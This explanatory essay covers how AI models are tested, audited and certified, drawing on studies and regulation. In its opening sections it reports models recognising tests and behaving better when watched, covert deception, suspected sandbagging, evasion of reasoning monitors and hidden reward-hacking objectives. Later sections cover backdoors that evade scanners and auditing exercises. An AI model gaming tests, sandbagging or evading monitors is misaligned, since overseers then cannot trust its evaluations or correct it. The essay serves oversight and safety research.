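Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes one of the first cases that a developer studied closely. In automated audits in 2025, Anthropic's model showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time, by saying so or by refusing to continue. Anthropic also found internal activity patterns that represented ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" and had grown stronger during training. When researchers suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspected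 a fairly innocent explanation, that noticing a test makes ethical principles more salient to the model, but it could not rule out that test awareness accounted for part of the model's low rate of deception.

Test recognition also makes it hard to judge whether a safety measure works. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training two models to reason about a set of rules against deception before they act. Covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI says some of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognizing tests.

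A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of its tests and never fails those, and fails a fraction f of the rest. The tester then measures

measured failure rate = (1 − r) × f

If r is 0.4, a measured failure rate of 1% could mean the model fails about 1.7% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. If r is 0.99, the same measured rate is compatible with a model that fails every time it doesn't suspect one. These are worst cases for a given r, because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. But testers tend to underestimate r, because they usually count only the cases in which the model writes down its suspicion.

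The 2026 figures for r are no longer small. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The rate on tests other than Apollo's could be quite different. OpenAI released the model in September 2026 with some excellent safety scores. In one new test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. Without production safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%.

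A drop from 48% to zero is too large to be chance in any test of reasonable size, so something about the model changed. It is less certain what changed, because a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could also score zero. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of these tests. It now states that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

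OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes passages from the system card that report more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, without giving a rate. They also report that the new model is better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. That makes r harder to estimate too, because testers mostly look for awareness in written reasoning.

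Mowshowitz suspects that the model also deliberately underperformed, or "sandbagged", on tests of dangerous biological knowledge. It scored slightly worse than its predecessor on some of those tests, while one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The suspicion is reasonable, but nobody has shown that the model scored below its ability on purpose, and the two sets of tests could disagree because they measure different skills.

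### How well auditors do

If tests alone can mislead, an auditor can look for hidden behaviour directly. The fairest way to measure an auditor's skill is a blind exercise, in which one team plants a behaviour and another tries to find it without knowing what it is.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test of whether auditors could discover a model's hidden objective. Anthropic trained the model to pursue high ratings by exploiting known flaws in the automated system that rated its answers, and to avoid admitting this. Four teams then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, as a customer would, and did not find it. Because the exercise included only this model, it could not measure how often auditors report a hidden objective in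 a model that has none.

In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared ten models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably identify them. Further training on correct answers tended to bring out a model's hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved the models that were not sandbagging, so it was prone to false alarms.

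*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* gives no detection rate, because there was only one defending team and it could not repeat the exercise blind once it knew the answers. Ten models are also too few for a precise rate. A team that judged all ten correctly could still have a true error rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Some methods looked better after the organisers revealed which models were sandbagging, but the paper treats this as weak evidence that they would have worked beforehand. It also finds that automated auditing agents have severe limitations and that people remain better at detection.

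Backdoor scanners are programs meant to detect a backdoor in any model without knowing its trigger. Chen and colleagues ran four of them (Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP) on their image classifiers before compilation. The scanners gave clearly suspicious scores to models with a conventional backdoor, but models whose backdoor would appear only after compilation scored about the same as clean ones. The trigger had no effect in the uncompiled models that the scanners examined. Scanning the compiled models instead can be difficult because they often lack the high-level structure that analysis tools need.

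*The Trigger in the Haystack*, published by Microsoft researchers in February 2026, describes a scanner for backdoors in language models. It relies on the fact that a model tends to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. The scanner extracts some of this memorised text, then looks for fragments that disturb the model's attention and output in a characteristic way. It needs the model's weights, so a customer of a closed service can't use it. It also works best when the trigger always produces much the same output, so a backdoor that inserts a different security flaw each time is harder to detect.

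An auditor can compare a model with an earlier version to look for what has changed, instead of searching the whole model. The simplest method is to compare the two versions' answers to ordinary inputs, but this will almost always miss a trigger because ordinary inputs rarely contain it. Chen and colleagues' released and compiled models agreed on nearly every clean picture. Comparing the numbers inside the models can reveal more. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave unrelated text to a model before and after fine-tuning and subtracted one set of internal values from the other. When they added an amplified version of the difference back into the model, it wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data, from which an auditor could learn what the extra training was about. Comparison works only if someone has kept the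 earlier version and that version is trustworthy.

### Whether planted behaviour is a fair test

Most of this evidence comes from behaviour that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than natural faults. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, the traces were so clear because the models had trained on a narrow set of similar examples, and mixing in unrelated text largely removed them. In 2024, Anthropic reported that a simple classifier applied to the internal activity of its sleeper agents predicted almost perfectly when one was about to misbehave, but cautioned that this might be a by-product of how it had inserted the behaviour. A tendency that develops gradually over the whole of training may leave no such signal.

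Planted behaviour can also be harder to find than an accidental fault, because somebody has worked to hide it. The tampered models that Egashira and colleagues built scored better on security than the originals, and a team of experts tried to outwit the auditors of the sandbagging models. Most of the tampered language models were small, with one to eight billion weights, and *Sleeper Agents* gives some reason to expect planted behaviour to be harder to remove from larger models.

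The objection therefore weakens evidence that tests and audits work much more than evidence that they fail. When a tampered model passes a safety test and later misbehaves, this shows that passing the test doesn't rule out later misbehavior, however artificial the tampering. When an auditor finds a planted objective, the result covers only that way of planting it, and the auditor's chance of finding a natural one remains unknown. An auditor's ability to detect test recognition can't be scored this way, because nobody planted the behavior and so there is no answer key for counting hits and false alarms.

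## What assurance levels and certification rules require

An assurance level grades the evidence behind a claim, not the quality of the product. Few people who rely on a certified model will ever repeat its tests, and they can't tell from the verdict alone whether the certifier spent an afternoon sending prompts to a service or six months inside the company. The assurance level shows them that difference. Because it grades only the evidence, even a weak product can have a high level if the claim about it is modest and well supported.

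### Levels for ordinary software

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, have seven assurance levels. At the lowest, EAL1, evaluators test the product's security functions against its documentation. At EAL4 they also examine the design and source code, and at EAL7 the developer must supply a formal, mathematical account of the design. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002, and Microsoft kept patching serious security holes in it for years. The certificate was still accurate, because the evaluators had checked Windows against requirements written for organisations whose users were not hostile, and EAL4 described how thoroughly they had checked.

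A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product. When the vendor changes the product, the vendor analyses how the change affects security. The certifying body then extends the certificate if the change is minor and requires a new evaluation if it is major.

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard mentioned in the first section, assigns software an assurance level based on the worst harm its failure could cause. That level determines how much evidence the developer must produce.

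| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code that tests must cover | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement, every outcome of every decision, and the separate effect of each condition | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and every outcome of every decision | 69 |
| C | Major | Every statement | 62 |
| D | Minor | No requirement | 26 |
| E | None | No requirement | 0 |

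Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. At level C, the tests must run the line that sounds the alarm at least once. At level B, they must also include a case in which the alarm stays silent. At level A, they must show that altitude and landing gear position can each switch the alarm on or off while the other stays the same.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), from the Open Source Security Foundation, grades only the record of how a file was built. Build level 1 requires that the record exist. At level 2 a hosted build service signs it, and at level 3 the service also isolates each build from the others and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps. A level 3 record for a model would be good evidence of which job produced the weights file, but it would not show whether that job had trained in a backdoor.

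### Full code coverage from two inputs

Code coverage is useful for ordinary software because special cases are visible in the code. Suppose somebody hides the instruction "if the applicant's number is 4417, approve" in a loan program. Tests written from the program's requirements would almost certainly never trigger it. The coverage report would show that the line never ran, and under DO-178C the developer would have to explain the line or remove it.

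The two-weight classifier from the first section makes its decisions with this code:

```
score = w1*a + w2*b
if score > 0: approve
else: refuse
```

With weights 2 and −1, the input (1, 1) scores 1 and runs the approval line, while (1, 3) scores −1 and runs the refusal line. Together they run every statement and both outcomes of the only decision, which has a single condition, so they meet even level A's coverage requirement. Neither test exposes the classifier's wrong approval of (5, 9), which the policy requires it to refuse because *b* is above 8. If a programmer had written that rule into the code, it would have been a separate branch, and full coverage would have required a test for it.

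Full coverage doesn't show that the weights are the certified ones either. If someone changes the second weight to −1.5, the same two inputs score 0.5 and −2.5, so the decisions and the coverage stay the same. But an applicant with (3, 5), who used to score 1, now scores −1.5 and is refused.

Larger networks have many more weights but hardly any more code, because they run the same few instructions in a loop. In tests for DeepXplore, a 2017 tool for testing neural networks, ten randomly chosen inputs covered all the code of each network but activated fewer than 34% of the neurons. DeepXplore therefore counts activated neurons instead of executed lines of code. Covering every neuron is harder in a big network, but this measure has a similar weakness. The two-weight classifier has only one neuron, and the same two inputs switch it on and off.

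DO-178C has a category, the *parameter data item*, for data that affects how a program behaves without being part of its code. Trained weights could fall into this category, and the developer would then have to show that the values in the file are correct. An engineer can do that for a table of fuel-tank sizes, but not for the individual weights of a trained network, because no requirement specifies what each weight should be.

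### Four levels for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. It recommends level 1 as the minimum for all such companies and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The paper describes the uncertainty in its cost estimates as very high.

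| Level | Duration | What the auditors can examine | Rough cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, and a little internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Already in January 2026 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals of key systems, samples of training logs, safety documents, staff | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
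| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and any internal process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and buildings at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, the auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, try to break the system's safeguards, and can switch off the filters that block certain inputs and outputs. They accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They can miss capabilities that only a skilled tester would bring out, differences between the company's documents and its practice, and deliberate concealment. The methods listed for this level don't include checking that customers get the same model that was tested.

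Auditors begin checking model identity at level 2. They develop statistical signatures of the models they have audited and use them to confirm that the company deploys the same ones. They also repeat a sample of the company's own tests and look for sandbagging. The strength of the identity check depends on which signatures they use. In the experiments described earlier, tests on ordinary answers rarely detected 8-bit versions. Auditors at this level can also see the model's raw token scores, which reveal much smaller changes, but they need the same scores from the live service for comparison.

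Level 2 auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the parts they sampled are typical of the rest. Brundage and colleagues accept that such an audit can miss hidden training runs, undisclosed systems and sophisticated fraud. The signatures are therefore better suited to catching mistakes, such as a server loading last month's version, than to catching a company that serves the audited model only to auditors.

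At level 3, automated monitoring checks for drift in the models' behaviour and for undisclosed training, and a certificate lapses automatically when something material changes. The auditors have full access to every model, so they could also hash the weights. The remaining blind spots are tampering with the monitoring system, collusion between several parties, and compromised hardware.

Hardware attestation appears only at level 4, which is meant to work even against a company or state that will cheat whenever it can. At this level, auditors also destroy samples of the hardware to look for tampering, make unannounced inspections and attack their own verification tools. These checks help against physical attacks such as *TEE.fail*. The stated limitations are evasion techniques that nobody has thought of and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography.

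Reserving attestation for the top level makes sense if the aim is to catch a determined cheat, but less sense if it is to catch honest errors. Attested reports from individual servers could help a level 2 auditor catch faults such as Anthropic's misrouted requests. Chip makers already sell processors that can attest what they have loaded, and checking a weight digest would probably add little to the cost of a million-dollar audit.

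The levels also apply more to a company than to any one model. Brundage and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that a company may run many variants of its flagship model, such as previews for partners and fine-tuned versions for single customers, and that an audit of the best-behaved one can mislead readers about the rest. They also warn of *configuration drift*, since the settings around a model may change for only some users or at certain times of day. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to expire automatically when a key assumption fails. A list of those assumptions that identifies the weights and settings would be more useful to a hospital that uses one model through one provider, because a company-wide level doesn't establish which variant the hospital is getting.

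Some of the people who proposed the levels have an interest in their adoption. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which test or evaluate AI systems or products, co-wrote the paper, as did staff of the AI Underwriting Company, which also helps fund the institute AVERI. Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, founded AVERI to promote such audits. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million when it launched, and it presents itself as a think tank that isn't looking for audit clients. The paper does propose strict limits on conflicts of interest, such as a rule at level 3 that the audited company may not pay the auditors.

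Adoption so far is mostly at the low end of the scale. Brundage and colleagues count some recent assessments as level 1, but concede that such short engagements wouldn't qualify as audits under some standards in other fields. Some of the tools needed for the higher levels exist as pilots. OpenMined, for instance, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on tests inside secure enclaves on H100 GPUs, where neither side sees the other's secrets. These tests have used only small systems that serve no customers. In September 2026, six large US companies agreed to use outside auditors, but their accord, described below, doesn't specify a level.

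### The EU: when a changed system counts as new

Laws and sector rules have to settle what happens to an approval when the model changes. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. These systems must pass a *conformity assessment*, which the provider carries out itself for many of the uses the Act lists. The European Commission's *Recital 128* says a system should count as new and undergo a new assessment if a change may affect its compliance or if its intended purpose changes. Article 43, in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the new assessment even if the modified system stays with its current user.

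A change is legally a *substantial modification* only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, stresses this part of the definition.

CERRE considers a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer reconfigures it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, the change is probably substantial. Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the model every year on the latest applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page, which changes neither code nor training data. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. This could replace every weight in the system and still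 not count as substantial if the first assessment had allowed for such upgrades, so a provider has a reason to make that assessment broad.

Conversely, a system's behaviour can change even though nobody has modified it. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second to monitor them afterwards, with looser alarm limits for patients the first scored as low-risk. The first system's vendor recalibrates its model under a plan it declared in advance. The scores now mean something different, so the second system may miss patients who are getting worse, although its own weights and settings would pass any identity check.

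After a substantial change, the provider doesn't have to repeat every test. CERRE notes that the EU's general guide to product rules lets a manufacturer skip tests of anything the change didn't affect. This is sensible for a machine with a new motor, but a learned model has no such separate parts. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on harmless coding tasks also made an untampered model more likely to comply with harmful requests. A provider who retested only the model's coding would have missed this change.

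The Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They call for evidence about behaviour and process, but none specifically requires proof that the deployed weights are the ones that were assessed. A provider still needs some such check, because it can't assess a change it hasn't noticed.

None of this applies to high-risk systems yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the starting date. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). In June 2026 the Commission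 was still preparing guidelines on which changes are substantial. General-purpose chat services mostly fall outside the scheme because they aren't high-risk, so they have no initial assessment to compare later versions against.

### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some changes to a medical device in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan* that the manufacturer submits with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and installing them, and their likely effects (FDA (2025), *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's guidance also explains which changes still need a new application, with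 a flowchart and worked examples (Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

Suppose a plan allows a company to retrain software that looks for strokes on brain scans, if it still finds at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The company retrains the model, measures 92% and installs the new version. Every weight may have changed, and the FDA has not reviewed the new model. The plan doesn't cover changing the software to look for tumours as well.

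These plans call for evidence about process and behaviour, with behaviour measured against limits that the FDA has seen in advance. They suit learned models better than a rule that treats every new hash as a new product. Their weak point is that a company that tests every update on the same scans will gradually fit the model to them, but fresh scans cost money and need labelling. The plan also doesn't show by itself that a particular hospital is running the latest validated version.

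Devices built on large language models raise a further problem, because another company may own the underlying model and update it. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on these devices, which is neither a rule nor draft guidance, and took comments until 19 October. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. The FDA recognises in the paper that a device can also change through its prompts, its guardrails or the way it retrieves information, and is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards (Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026)).

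### Aviation: rules still in draft

Aviation authorities are the strictest certifiers, but their rules for learned models are the least complete. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that regulators will have to assess the training data and validation methods as well as the software, and that engineers must establish the limits within which a model works.

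EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September the agency still had to respond to them. It also plans a second proposal to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation (AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). Meanwhile, it has been working on individual projects. One of its managers said an AI system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment in service (CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*).

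EASA's concept papers, which guide applicants until there are binding rules, address the possibility that the model tested differs from the model deployed. The 2024 edition distinguishes the trained model from the *inference model*, the version that runs on the aircraft. The applicant has to identify every conversion or optimisation step between the two, along with the tools and hardware involved, and verify that no step has harmed the model's required properties. An applicant would therefore have to test a quantised or compiled model in its final form. The June 2026 edition also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and more highly automated systems.

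A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is working on a matching development standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Early drafts of the standard concentrate on models that engineers train beforehand and then freeze, which avoids the problem of a model that keeps learning in flight. The drafts also provide for a precise description of the trained model, which implementers must reproduce exactly or within a stated tolerance.

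Of the regimes described here, aviation comes closest to requiring evidence about weights, behaviour and process together. DO-178C already controls how code and parameter data are loaded onto an aircraft, so an identity check on a file of weights would fit existing practice. Evidence about behaviour is harder to supply because the requirements must be precise enough to verify. Developers can write such requirements for a network that detects other aircraft within a defined range, but not yet for a general-purpose language model.

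### The White House accord: auditors by the end of the year

The most immediate deadlines come from a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies committed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

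CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the administration and the companies set deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor, and announce how they will introduce controls to keep models from getting into technical systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then.

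The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) quotes him describing the approach as "self-policing". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so the depth of an audit will depend on what each company negotiates. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a team for three weeks or for three years.

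The accord calls for evidence about process. The internal controls should monitor what the models can do and how they behave, but the outside auditor's job is to judge whether those controls work. An auditor could find that they all work without comparing the deployed weights with the weights that passed the tests.
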